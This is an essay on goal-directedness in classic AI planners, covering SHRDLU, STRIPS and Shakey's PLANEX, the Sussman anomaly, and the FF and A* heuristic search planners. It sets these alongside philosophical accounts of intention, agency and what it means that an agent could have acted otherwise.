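William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, pointed out that such explanations leave out the reasons for the rules. One rule was not to give tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could cite the rule, but it had no record that the drug discolours growing teeth. SHRDLU has the same limitation. Its tree shows that it moved the pyramid to clear the red cube, but not why a cube needs a clear top before the hand can grasp it.

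### Anscombe's question

Elizabeth Anscombe used the same question to define intentional action. In *Intention* (1957), she proposed that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Someone who knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window made them jump can explain what happened, but only by giving a cause, not a reason.

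Her best-known example is a man pumping poisoned water into the cistern of a house. He is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to poison the people in the house. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on the book, that the agent reasons from end to means, and the question "Why?" brings out these descriptions in the reverse order. SHRDLU's tree has this property too. The program plans down from the request to the movements of the hand, and "why?" leads back up. The tree does not include effects that served no goal, such as the loss of free space on the table.

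SHRDLU only roughly matches Anscombe's example, in which the man performs one action that has several descriptions. In those circumstances, moving his arm up and down *is* filling the cistern. SHRDLU's events are instead stages of larger events, as picking up the pyramid is a stage of building the stack. Anscombe might not have minded this difference, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy she drew no sharp line between explaining what someone is doing by a larger action already under way and explaining it by one still to come.

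More importantly, SHRDLU's answers depend on stored goals. According to the Encyclopedia, Anscombe explains intention without treating it as a mental state. So a philosopher who follows her cannot argue that SHRDLU has intentions simply because its memory contains a goal that caused its movements. That argument fits Davidson's causal account better.

### Knowing without observation

Anscombe's question also applies only to what a person knows they are doing. They can refuse it by truthfully saying, "I was not aware I was doing that." According to Frey (2023), which descriptions of an action are intentional depends on what the agent knows about the performance and how that knowledge relates to the agent's reasons. This knowledge must be *without observation*. Someone opening a window does not normally find out what they are doing by watching their own arm. Anscombe also uses the term *practical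 knowledge*. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* takes the two terms to refer to the same thing, and traces the first to Wittgenstein's late writings and the second to medieval thinkers, notably Aquinas.

SHRDLU seems to pass this test, but only because it cannot observe anything and answers from its stored events. Winograd pretends that the robot has an eye, but the program starts with complete information about the scene and updates it with each move.

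In another of Anscombe's examples, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper should change what is in the basket. If an engineer connected SHRDLU to a real arm and a block slipped from its grip, the program's record would still have the block on the stack. The program would not correct the record, as the detective would, or put the block back, as the shopper would, because it receives no information that the block has slipped. People know what they are trying to do without watching themselves, but they can usually notice when it hasn't worked.

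SHRDLU can also report little about its own abilities. When the person asks whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, the program answers that it doesn't know, because the scene contains no example. The person then tells it to stack up two pyramids, and it tries and fails. The procedures determine what the robot can do, but the part of the program that answers questions cannot examine them.

Finally, the dialogue's questions about reasons are all about past actions, whereas Anscombe was largely concerned with what people are doing now. MYCIN does better here because a doctor can type WHY while the program is still pursuing the goal.

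### "Because you asked me to"

Each of SHRDLU's earlier answers names something the program was trying to bring about, but its last answer names something that had already happened. In the code, this last answer is a fixed symbol that the program stores as the reason for every goal that comes from a typed command, regardless of the command or who typed it.

Anscombe uses almost the same sentence, "I put it down because he told me to", to show that the distinction between a mental cause and a reason is not always sharp. She suggests that the more an action looks like a mere response, the more inclined we are to speak of a cause. We are more inclined to speak of a reason if the agent attached some significance to the instruction, or had thoughts and questions about it. SHRDLU may ask the person what a phrase means, but its questions are only about what the person wants or how to do it. It has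 no step for considering whether to comply, so by this standard the request looks more like a cause.

A person could usually keep giving reasons after SHRDLU has stopped. Someone who put a book down because the librarian told them to might add that they want to be allowed back. Anscombe thought that the answers end when the agent names something desirable about the aim. If someone says they want a saucer of mud but can't say what would be good about having one, we don't understand them. Winograd's program has a relation called "like", which it uses to record which objects the person has said they like. A single rule makes the robot like everything. But the block-moving procedures that Winograd prints don't use the relation, so the robot's likes can't explain anything it does.

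### Borrowed meanings and borrowed goals

The philosopher John Searle had a more basic objection. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines sitting in a room with a set of rules, written in English, for answering notes in Chinese. People outside find his answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, and says the argument applies to SHRDLU, among other programs. He argues that any meaning in such a program is in the minds of the people who write and use it. If he is right, only the person reading SHRDLU's answer "because you asked me to" understands it as being about a request.

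SHRDLU's symbols are harder to reinterpret than those of the General Problem Solver, which would have treated a son and a parcel the same way. SHRDLU turns the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" into a short program that searches the scene for a matching object, which the hand can then pick up. But the object is only a set of entries in the computer's memory and a drawing on the screen.

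A real arm and camera would not satisfy Searle either. He argued that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and the person inside still wouldn't know what they stood for. Critics have also objected that the person is only one part of the system, and that the system as a whole might understand. Searle answered that he could memorize all the rules and so become the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The dispute remains unsettled.

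Even if SHRDLU's symbols mean nothing to it, the program is still goal-directed in the structural sense, because its stored goal of clearing the red cube caused the pyramid to move. This assumes that something can count as a representation even when its meaning depends on people. Searle's argument does cast doubt on the further claim that SHRDLU has beliefs and desires, which must be about something in their own right.

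Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), criticize artificial agents on different grounds. They hold that an agent must meet three conditions. It must distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity, rather than only being defined by an observer. It must sometimes initiate changes in how it interacts with its surroundings. And its interactions must be able to succeed or fail by a norm that comes from the agent itself, depending on whether they help or harm the processes that keep it going.

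The bacterium, their example of a minimal agent, meets all three conditions: it builds its own membrane, changes its own swimming direction, and dies if it doesn't find food. SHRDLU arguably meets the second, since its hand moves the blocks and not the other way round. But people decide where the program ends and the rest of the computer begins, and a failed stack is a failure only by the standards of the person who wanted it, because the program continues to exist either way. A robot that recharged its own battery would come a little closer, but it still wouldn't build and repair itself as a bacterium does.

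The usual reply to both kinds of borrowing is that human goals also come from outside. People get hunger from evolution and many of their ambitions from parents and neighbours, and a warehouse worker may stack boxes because a supervisor said so. Nobody concludes that the worker isn't acting. The reply is right that a goal's outside origin doesn't rule out agency, since otherwise there would be no human agents.

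Barandiaran and his colleagues can answer that what matters is whether the goal now helps the system continue, wherever the goal came from. Hunger strikers are a problem for that answer because they pursue a goal even though doing so harms their bodies. Defenders of the view can reply that habits and social identities also maintain themselves, and that a hunger strike may help maintain an identity. But the view then no longer depends on metabolism, which makes it harder to explain why a machine could not qualify.

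The worker and SHRDLU both get a goal from someone else's request, but the worker also wants to go home on time and avoid a bad back, and may refuse the supervisor's request for either reason. SHRDLU has no other goals that could count against a request, so it refuses only what it cannot interpret or cannot do.

### Programs that change their goals

Some later programs can drop a goal and adopt another while they are carrying out a plan. Researchers call this *goal reasoning* or *goal-driven autonomy*. Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues, in *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*, explain what it adds by treating an ordinary planner as a function:

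φ(γ, *I*, *S*<sub>g</sub>) = π

Here γ gives the state that each action leads to, *I* is the initial state, *S*<sub>g</sub> is the set of states that satisfy the goal, and π is the resulting plan. The goal is one of the inputs, so the planner cannot change it.

Their example of a problem that needs more than a standard planner is an adventure game. The game world has finitely many states, each action has a fixed result, and nothing changes unless the player acts, so it is almost as simple as the blocks world. But the player's quests change during the game, and such a planner has no systematic way to deal with that.

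Setting subgoals produces new goals and a choice of which to work on first. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues admit that this fits the usual list of features of goal reasoning, but note that researchers use the term for something else. Typical goal-reasoning programs compare observations with predictions. When the two differ, the programs look for an explanation and set a new goal in response to it.

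Such a program would improve on SHRDLU with the real arm. If a block slipped, it could detect the mismatch, suspend the stacking and adopt the goal of testing its grip. Asked why it was testing its grip, it could answer that the block had fallen unexpectedly, without mentioning any request. It might also abandon a request when something more urgent came up, which SHRDLU cannot do.

This would not answer Searle, because the observations would still be symbols in a program. It also would not satisfy Barandiaran and his colleagues, unless the program's own existence depended on the goals it chose. And somebody has to write the rules that determine which surprises lead to which goals. According to Cardona-Rivera and colleagues, Paredes and Ruml (2017) argue that goal reasoning is only planning at several levels of abstraction. If so, the goal the program gave up was a subgoal of some more general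 goal that stayed the same, such as keeping the arm in working order. If a person asked "why?" about that goal too, the answer would again be that somebody had given it to the program.

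## STRIPS and the robot Shakey: planning from the effects of actions

From 1966 to 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute worked on a robot called Shakey. It could fail at what it was doing, unlike SHRDLU, which could not drop a block because its blocks existed only in the program's records. Shakey was a rack of electronics on battery-powered wheels, with a television camera, a range-finder, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes. A separate computer controlled it by radio. On that computer, STRIPS (the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver) planned the robot's actions, and another program, PLANEX, supervised the robot as it carried them out.

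### What an action adds and deletes

STRIPS represents a state as a list of logical formulas, such as one for the robot's position and one for the position of each box. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, describe each kind of action with a precondition, a list of formulas to delete and a list of formulas to add. Put into words, their description of pushing is:

```
Push object k from place m to place n
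  Precondition:  robot at m, k at m
  Delete:        robot at m, k at m
  Add:           robot at n, k at n
```

To predict the result of an action, STRIPS removes the formulas on the delete list from the current list and inserts those on the add list. Everything else stays as it was. A light that was on before the push is still on afterwards, although nobody has specified how pushing affects lights.

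This convention deals with part of the *frame problem*, which is how to state what an action leaves unchanged. In ordinary logic, "pushing the box puts it by the window" does not imply that the light stays on. A planner that relies on proof alone therefore needs a separate statement for each action and each fact that the action doesn't affect. The parcel errand has seven actions, counting each direction of travel separately, and four facts. Each action changes one fact, so the errand would need 21 such statements. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes experiments in which the robot had eight kinds of action and a world model of 170 formulas, which would require well over a thousand statements. Cordell Green's earlier planner, which did everything by proof, could not solve a version of a three-box gathering problem that STRIPS solved with four actions.

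The convention gives a way to write down what stays the same, but facts derived from what changed can remain in the model after they stop being true. Suppose the model contains the positions of two boxes and the derived fact that they are next to each other. Pushing one box away deletes its old position but not the derived fact, which isn't on the delete list. Fikes and Nilsson therefore treated some facts, such as positions, as primitive, and stored each derived fact with the primitive facts it depends on. Before STRIPS uses a derived fact, it checks that all of these primitive facts are still in the model.

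The convention also can't ensure that an action is described correctly. If a cup is on a box, pushing the box moves the cup too, but the cup will stay in its old place in the model unless the programmer anticipated this. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor have used the name "frame problem" for the wider question of how a mind can tell which of its beliefs to reconsider when something happens. STRIPS doesn't answer that question, because the programmer has decided in advance which facts each action affects.

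To find a plan, STRIPS tries to prove the goal from the current model. If the proof cannot be completed, the program searches for an action whose add list would let the proof continue, and makes that action's precondition a subgoal. This is the means-ends analysis of the General Problem Solver, with the unfinished proof serving as the difference between the current model and the goal.

STRIPS sometimes produced plans with unnecessary steps. In one task, the robot had to turn on a light switch that it could reach only from the top of a box, although the real robot could not climb boxes or work switches. After nearly two minutes of computing, STRIPS produced a plan to go to a box, climb onto it, climb off it, push it to the switch, climb onto it again and turn on the light. The robot had to be on a box, and the box had to be next to the switch. STRIPS seems to have planned for one requirement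 before taking the other into account.

### Regression

Add and delete lists also allow backward chaining to be stated as an exact rule, which planning researchers call *regression*. Given a set of conditions *G* that must hold after an action *a*, the rule gives the conditions that must hold before *a*.

If *S* is the state before the action, the state afterwards is

*S*′ = (*S* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

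where del(*a*) and add(*a*) are the two lists. Take any condition in *G*. If *a* adds it, it will hold afterwards whether or not it held before. If *a* does not add it, it must already hold in *S*, and *a* must not delete it. Suppose that *a* deletes nothing in *G*. Then *S* has to contain every condition in *G* that *a* does not add, and it also has to contain the preconditions of *a*, or the action could not take place. The new set of goals is therefore

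*G*′ = (*G* − add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*)

Carrying out *a* produces a state that satisfies *G* exactly when the starting state satisfies *G*′. A planner uses the rule only for actions that add at least part of *G*, because any other action would leave it with all its old goals and possibly some new ones.

In the parcel errand, *G* is "robot in hall, robot has parcel". Walking from the storeroom to the hall adds the first condition and requires the robot to be in the storeroom with the door unlocked, so *G*′ is "robot has parcel, robot in storeroom, door unlocked". Picking up the parcel also adds part of *G*, but making it the last action gives a *G*′ of "robot in hall, robot in storeroom". The rule does not reject this set, so the planner also needs the information that nothing can be in two places at once.

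STRIPS instead applied actions to its model as soon as their preconditions held. A chart of planners by Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990), in *AI Planning*, lists regression as the contribution of Richard Waldinger and the program WARPLAN. One reason to prefer regression is that it tracks all the goals at every step, which matters when they interfere with one another.

### The Sussman anomaly

The standard example of such interference is the Sussman anomaly. Gerald Sussman discussed it in his 1973 doctoral dissertation, according to Futility Closet's *The Sussman Anomaly* (2024). Block C is on top of block A, which is on a table, and block B is on the table by itself. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The robot can move only one block at a time, and only if the block is *clear*, meaning nothing is on top of it.

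```
  Start:              Goal:

                        A
    C                   B
    A    B              C
```

The goal has two conditions, "A on B" and "B on C", and the obvious approach is to achieve one and then the other. Suppose the planner works on "A on B" first. It moves C to the table and puts A on B. To achieve "B on C", it must then move B, but A is on top of B, so it has to take A off and undo the first condition.

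Starting with "B on C" is worse. The planner can put B on C immediately, but this buries A under two blocks. To get A out, it must take B off C, which undoes that goal.

A planner that keeps returning to whichever goal is unsatisfied will eventually achieve both. It needs five moves if it starts with "A on B" and seven if it starts with "B on C". The shortest plan takes only three moves, putting C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. The first move is a step towards "A on B", the second achieves "B on C", and the third achieves "A on B", so a planner can't produce this plan by appending a plan for one goal to a plan for the other.

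Regression does find it. The three moves have these descriptions:

| Move | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C from A to table | C on A, C clear | C on table, A clear | C on A |
| B from table to C | B on table, B clear, C clear | B on C | B on table, C clear |
| A from table to B | A on table, A clear, B clear | A on B | A on table, B clear |

Putting B on C cannot be the last move, because the set of conditions before it would include both "A on B" and "B clear". Putting A on B can be. Working backwards from there gives:

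| Move, from last to first | Conditions that must hold before it |
|---|---|
| (The goal itself) | A on B, B on C |
| A from table to B | B on C, A on table, A clear, B clear |
| B from table to C | A on table, A clear, B on table, B clear, C clear |
| C from A to table | C on A, C clear, A on table, B on table, B clear |

The bottom row describes the starting position, so the plan is complete.

### Causal links

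Regression commits the planner to a sequence from the beginning, even if the order of some steps makes no difference. A *partial-order planner* leaves steps unordered until it has a reason to order them. It tracks these reasons with *causal links*, which record that one action supplies a condition to a later action. It treats the starting position as an action that supplies the initial facts, and the goal as a final action that needs the goal conditions.

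For the Sussman anomaly, the planner adds a move for each goal condition, and then moves C to the table because the move of A needs A to be clear. The links that matter are:

| Supplied by | Condition | Supplied to |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C clear | C to table |
| C to table | A clear | A onto B |
| Start | B clear | B onto C |
| A onto B | A on B | Goal |
| B onto C | B on C | Goal |

So far the only ordering constraint is that C must go to the table before A goes onto B. The planner then checks whether any action could break a link by deleting its condition between the supplier and the user. Putting A on B deletes "B clear", which the move of B needs. To protect the link, the planner must place A's move either before the supplier or after the user. The supplier is the start, and nothing can come before it, so A has to move after B. Putting B on C likewise deletes "C clear", which the move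 of C needs, so B has to move after C. These two constraints give the order C, B, A.

The repair works because the planner has recorded what each step is for. SHRDLU also stored reasons, which it used to answer questions. A planner can also use a causal link to detect when a change to the plan would remove something a later step depends on. The chart by Hendler and colleagues lists "goal structure", an early form of the same record, as new in NONLIN, a 1970s planner.

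### How hard planning can be

Problems with three blocks are easy, but planning quickly gets harder as problems grow. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a planning problem of this kind has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Bylander (1991), in *Complexity Results for Planning*, had already reported that this holds even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects.

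No known method solves every planning problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, although nobody has proved it. Sometimes even the shortest plan is impractically long. The Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles that GPS solved, takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* discs, which is more than a billion for thirty discs.

The result is about the worst case, so some planning problems can still be easy. In the blocks world, for example, a program can always put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up, with at most two moves per block. A large part of the general difficulty comes from actions that delete facts, because one step can then undo what another has achieved. Bylander found that if actions can make facts true but never false, the problem becomes NP-complete, which researchers believe is easier though still difficult.

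The proof applies to any computing system that tries to solve the planning problem. If human thinking is a form of computation, people have no general shortcut either, so the result does not support the idea that people plan in a way that machines cannot. It implies that any planner in a large world has to compromise and may fail to find a plan that exists. STRIPS, for instance, abandoned each attempted proof after a preset amount of effort.

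One way to cope is to reuse old plans. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, had STRIPS replace the particular boxes, doors and rooms in a finished plan with variables, and store the result as a single large action. When the task was to go into the next room and push three boxes together, STRIPS took 14 minutes without stored plans and under 5 minutes with them. It solved another problem, which needed eleven steps, in about nine minutes with stored plans but could not solve it without them.

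### Carrying out a plan in a world that changes

STRIPS only edits lists of formulas. Each action in its plan has a separate routine that moves the robot, and the routine might not produce the effects listed for that action. Peter Hart, one of Shakey's designers, writes in Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues' *Shakey* (2017) that a chasm separates a planner for a physical robot from one that only has to print its plan.

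The routines themselves dealt with small problems. Each was a list of conditions paired with actions. The computer went down the list, carried out the action for the first true condition and started again from the top. The routine for going through a door started with "if the robot is in front of the door and the door is open, go through". Later lines were for lining the robot up with the doorway, taking a picture if it was unclear whether the door was open, and giving up if the door was closed. If the robot missed the doorway, the first true condition on the next pass was further down the list, such as the one for lining the robot up, and the computer carried out that action instead.

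PLANEX dealt with larger problems. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) defines a *kernel* for each point in a plan, which is the set of conditions that must hold there for the rest of the plan to work. The kernel after the last step is the goal. The kernel before any step contains that step's preconditions and everything in the next kernel that the step does not add. This is the regression rule, so the right-hand column of the regression table above lists the kernels of the Sussman plan.

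PLANEX stores the kernels in a *triangle table*. Each cell holds the conditions that one action supplies to another, which is the same information as in a causal link. Each kernel is a rectangular block of cells. Before every step, PLANEX looks for the kernel nearest the goal whose conditions are all true in the current world model. If that kernel is the goal itself, PLANEX stops. Otherwise it runs the step that follows the kernel. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

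Shakey had no arm, but suppose a robot with an arm runs the Sussman plan this way and has just moved C to the table. If a passer-by puts B on C, the kernel before the last move becomes true, and PLANEX skips to that move. If the passer-by puts C back on A, only the kernel at the start is true, so the robot moves C again. If the passer-by puts A on C, no kernel is true. STRIPS then searches for a way to make one true, and finds that moving A to the table is enough to return the robot to the old plan.

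Fikes works through a longer case that he expected the robot to be able to handle. The robot has to gather three boxes, one of which is in another room, and its model contains three errors. It puts box 1 in the wrong place, when the box is in fact already next to box 2. It lacks a box that stands in the robot's way. And it has a closed door as open. The plan has six steps:

1. Go to box 1.
2. Push it to box 2.
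3. Go into the other room.
4. Go to box 3.
5. Push it into the room with the other boxes.
6. Push it to box 2.

On its way to box 1, the robot bumps into the unknown box. The routine backs away, takes a picture and adds the box to the model. The same kernel is still the highest true one, so PLANEX runs the step again, and this time the routine plans a path round the obstacle. When the robot finds nothing where box 1 should be, the routine takes another picture and corrects the box's position in the model. The model now shows boxes 1 and 2 side by side, so PLANEX skips the push and sends the robot to the other room. There the robot discovers that the door is closed, and no kernel is true. STRIPS plans a detour through a third room, and the robot follows it to box 3 and pushes the box back. PLANEX then returns to the original plan and carries out its last step.

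Stored plans with variables gave PLANEX more freedom. In an imaginary example from Fikes and colleagues, the robot is about to push a box to a window so that it can climb up and close it, but finds a different box already there. The plan requires only that some box be at the window, so PLANEX uses that one. PLANEX would also have improved the plan for the light switch by skipping the steps of climbing on and off the box, because the conditions for pushing it were already true once the robot was next to it.

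Fikes and colleagues point out that most of these problems would disappear if the system replanned from scratch after every step, but the computers of the time were too slow. Using a triangle table instead takes less computation. The table amounts to a partial policy, because it gives an action for every situation in which some kernel is true. Nilsson later proposed such tables as a programming language for robots. A recent blog post with the same title as the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describes work for a 2026 conference that combines regression with variables to learn policies. It claims that these policies beat the best existing results in planning.

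A robot that follows a triangle table differs from the errand robot with the hand-written table because the triangle table contains the goal, in its bottom row. If a programmer adds the condition "door 3 is closed" to that row, the regression rule places it in every kernel, because no step of the old plan supplies it. If door 3 is open, all the kernels become false, and PLANEX calls STRIPS. The hand-written table has no entry that a programmer could change to get this result.

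### Plasticity and persistence

The philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to explain what makes behaviour goal-directed in terms of plasticity and persistence, without mentioning minds or causes in the future. Behaviour has *plasticity* if the system can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes. It has *persistence* if the system makes up for interference and still reaches the goal. The idea is still in use; Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, for example, builds a definition of teleology on Braithwaite's 1947 account of plasticity.

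The Sussman problem is small enough to measure both features. Three blocks can be arranged in thirteen ways: one with all of them on the table, six with one pair stacked, and six with all three in a tower. The table compares four ways of using a planner, assuming that each move works as described.

| Method | Starting arrangements from which it is sure to reach the goal | If somebody puts C back on A after the first move |
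|---|---|---|
| Run the three-move plan without checking | 1 | Fails |
| Make a new plan for each start, then run it without checking | 13 | Fails |
| Run the three-move plan with PLANEX's rule, but never replan | 4 | Succeeds |
| Run PLANEX's rule and replan when no kernel is true | 13 | Succeeds |

A finished plan run blindly therefore fails on both counts. It produces the right movements for one starting situation and doesn't adjust them to their results. Adding a planner lets the robot start anywhere, but only monitoring lets it persist when something interferes. This counts against treating the planner alone as the goal-directed system, at least in Braithwaite and Nagel's sense, because their criterion applies to the planner, monitor, sensors and wheels together.

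Some things that pass the test do not seem to have goals. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back if pushed. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the disturbance and the correction be able to vary independently. The marble fails this requirement because its distance from the bottom determines the force that pulls it back, so a disturbance always produces its own correction. Shakey meets the requirement, and so counts as goal-directed, partly because it can fail to detect a disturbance. Somebody can move a box without affecting what the robot does until a sensor registers the change.

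PLANEX can miss many changes in the world because it checks its kernels against the world model, not against the world itself. Suppose somebody separates boxes 1 and 2 while the robot is fetching box 3. If the robot neither bumps into them nor photographs them when it returns, the goal will still be true in the model and PLANEX will stop. In the experiments Nilsson describes, the model marked the contents of every room but one as known, and the system used these marks to decide when to take pictures. A new box in a "known" room could therefore go unseen until the robot hit it.

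Fikes also states that a true kernel guarantees success only if the actions have the effects listed in their descriptions. If the push bar is broken, a push leaves the box where it was, the same kernel stays true and PLANEX issues the same push again. Fikes's printed procedure does not count attempts, so unless the push routine reports something new, the robot will keep pushing until its battery runs out. The sphex wasp repeats itself in a similar way with its prey. *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, a 1972 report by Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, describes the plans of that period as suited to single robots with single goals in static environments.

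Shakey meets the criterion within those limits, but the limits also expose a weakness in the criterion, which measures both whether a system has a goal and how well it reaches it. A person who spends all day looking for a lost dog in the wrong town will not find it, wherever the search starts. The person therefore does worse than the marble by this measure, yet nobody doubts what the person is trying to do. In the structural sense, the search is goal-directed for the same reason as the trip of the driver who was wrong about the supermarket, and so is Shakey's behaviour when it stops in front of boxes that somebody has moved apart.

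In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama require more than plasticity and persistence. They say a system must start an action in relation to a goal, adjust it to disturbances, and end it in a meaningful way, by registering success, persisting, or giving up coherently. PLANEX does much of this. It chooses each step by its relation to the goal, retries or replans after a disturbance, and stops when it finds the goal true. It is weakest at giving up, as the broken push bar shows. But Barandiaran and Rama also connect a system's goals to the way its activity maintains its own organization. Shakey fails this condition for the same reason as SHRDLU.

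## A forward-search planner: what it means that it could have acted otherwise

Many of the most successful planners since 2000 search forwards from the present state, guided by a heuristic they derive automatically from the action models. To produce a plan, such a program predicts the results of many actions that the plan leaves out. On one view of free will, those rejected actions explain what people mean when they say somebody could have acted otherwise. The opposing view is that a deterministic program could never have done anything else, so it never had a choice.

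### A problem in which nothing is undone

A truck at a depot has to fetch a parcel from A, leave it at B and return to the depot. The map also shows a garage, and a direct road joins every pair of places. The shortest plan has five actions: drive to A, load, drive to B, unload, drive to the depot.

A heuristic has to estimate this number much faster than the planner could find the plan. In the late 1990s, Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner's program HSP did so by considering an easier problem, in which actions add facts but never delete any. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, describe a planner that uses the same simplification and outperformed every other fully automatic planner at a competition in 2000. They take each STRIPS action *o* and empty its delete list:

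(pre(*o*), add(*o*), del(*o*)) becomes (pre(*o*), add(*o*), ∅)

A plan for the easier problem is a *relaxed plan*, and FF uses the number of actions in it as the estimate. The relaxed plan for the delivery has four actions: drive to A, load, drive to B, unload. It leaves out the trip back because "truck at depot" was true at the start and never stops being true. By the end of the relaxed plan, the truck is at the depot, at A and at B. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), on the planner that won in 2004, describes the same simplification as letting a variable, such as the truck's position, hold several values at once.

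FF finds the relaxed plan by listing what could become true after one step, two steps and so on:

| Step | New facts |
|---|---|
| 0 | Truck at depot, parcel at A |
| 1 | Truck at A, truck at B, truck at garage |
| 2 | Parcel in truck |
| 3 | Parcel at B, parcel at depot, parcel at garage |

Both goal conditions are on the list by step 3. FF then works backwards and picks an action for each fact it needs. Since no action deletes anything, no action can undo what another achieves, so FF never has to backtrack. It runs in polynomial time. (The deletion-free problems that Bylander found to be NP-complete included actions that require a fact to be false, which FF's relaxed actions never do.) Finding the *shortest* relaxed plan is still NP-hard, as *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) points out, so FF accepts a relaxed plan that may be longer than necessary.

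HSP used a cruder estimate, which treats every fact as a separate task. If two parcels at A have to go to B, HSP counts four actions for each, or eight in total, although the truck can carry both and the real plan takes seven. FF's relaxed plan includes each drive once, which gives six.

### How A* uses the estimate

Hart and Nilsson, who worked on Shakey, published the search method A* with Bertram Raphael in 1968. For each state *s* that it has reached but not yet explored, A* calculates

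*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)

where *g* is the number of actions taken so far and *h* is the estimate of how many remain. It always explores the state with the lowest sum next. With relaxed plans as the estimate, a run on the delivery goes like this:

| State explored | *g* | *h* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck at depot, parcel at A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Truck at A, parcel at A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Truck at A, parcel in truck | 2 | 3 | 5 |
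| Truck at B, parcel in truck | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Truck at B, parcel at B | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Truck at depot, parcel at B | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The estimate stays at four after the first drive because the truck has left the depot and the relaxed plan now includes the trip back. Driving to the garage first would give a sum of 1 + 5 = 6, so A* records that state but never explores it. Of the twenty possible states, A* explores between five and seven before it reaches the goal, depending on how it breaks ties. With no estimate, it would explore between eleven and nineteen.

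If the estimate is never too high, the first plan that A* finds is a shortest plan. When A* picks a goal state, every other state on its list has a sum at least as high, and no plan through one of those states can be shorter than that state's sum. The length of the shortest relaxed plan is never too high, because any real plan would still work if actions never deleted facts. FF's estimate is quicker to compute but can be too high.

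Planners often give up the guarantee anyway to save time. FF searches outwards only until it finds a state with a lower estimate, then commits to that state. In the delivery, it commits to driving to A and loading. From there, either driving to B or driving back to the depot lowers the estimate to two, because the relaxed plan treats a truck at the depot as already home. Going back to the depot would lead to a plan of six actions. FF drops a branch if the branch seems to have achieved some goal too early, and this check should catch the mistake.

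*The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes LAMA, which won the 2008 competition. LAMA combines FF's heuristic with a count of *landmarks*, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan, such as the parcel being in the truck. It first looks for any plan at all, then runs A*, ranking states by *g* + *w* × *h*. A large weight *w* favours states that seem close to the goal, and LAMA lowers it in later rounds to find better plans. LAMA's heuristics also considered action costs, but Richter and Westphal found that in some kinds of problem, a search that ignored costs solved far more.

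### "Could" as a label in a search

Suppose the truck has set off for A, and somebody asks whether it could have gone to the garage. The planner is deterministic, so if it ran again from the same starting point, it would send the truck to A again. But it did consider sending the truck to the garage, and rejected that option for a reason.

In his 2008 essay *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky argues that "could" refers to the part of a search that marks states as reachable. A forward-search program keeps a growing collection of states it has found a way to reach, in effect labelling them "reachable from the start". Reachability carries over from one step to the next, so if San Francisco is reachable from San Jose and Berkeley from San Francisco, then Berkeley is reachable from San Jose. The program has to treat the actions themselves as reachable from the outset, or the search could not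 begin.

Yudkowsky thinks that the human brain has an instinctive planner with a similar label, and that the label feels like being able to do something. People then mistake a feature of their own search for a feature of the world. When they hear that the world is deterministic, they take this to mean that only one action is possible, which contradicts their feeling that several are. He compares this with a coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at, where the even odds describe the observer's ignorance rather than the coin.

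He also argues that a deterministic planner needs the label. To choose an action by its consequences, it must suppose that it takes each action in turn, work out what follows, and compare the results. All but one of these suppositions will turn out false, and the program cannot determine which one is true until it has finished. "The truck could have gone to the garage" then means that the truck would have got there if the planner had chosen that action. This can be true even if it was physically impossible for that planner to choose it. In the same sense, a man who would never choose to jump off a cliff could jump and hit the ground, even though it is impossible that he will.

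The errand robot with the hand-written table directly outputs its only possible action, so Yudkowsky overstates the point when he says that nobody can write a decision algorithm that does this. His claim holds for programs that choose by predicting consequences. This restriction is an advantage of the account, because it explains why talk of options suits the planner better than the table.

The label also has to come from the right search. While FF is computing its estimate, it treats the truck as able to be in three places at once, which is impossible. Even the main search can be wrong. If a bridge on the road to the garage has collapsed and the map doesn't show it, the planner will count the garage as reachable although the truck could not have got there. The label explains why the planner treats an action as open, but whether "it could have" is true also depends on the roads.

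### Cutting the wires

In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher distinguished machines that respond to situations by fixed rules from *choice machines*, which select an action partly by evaluating the expected consequences of several alternatives. A choice machine can be fully deterministic, but Drescher argued that it still makes real choices because its evaluation produces the action.

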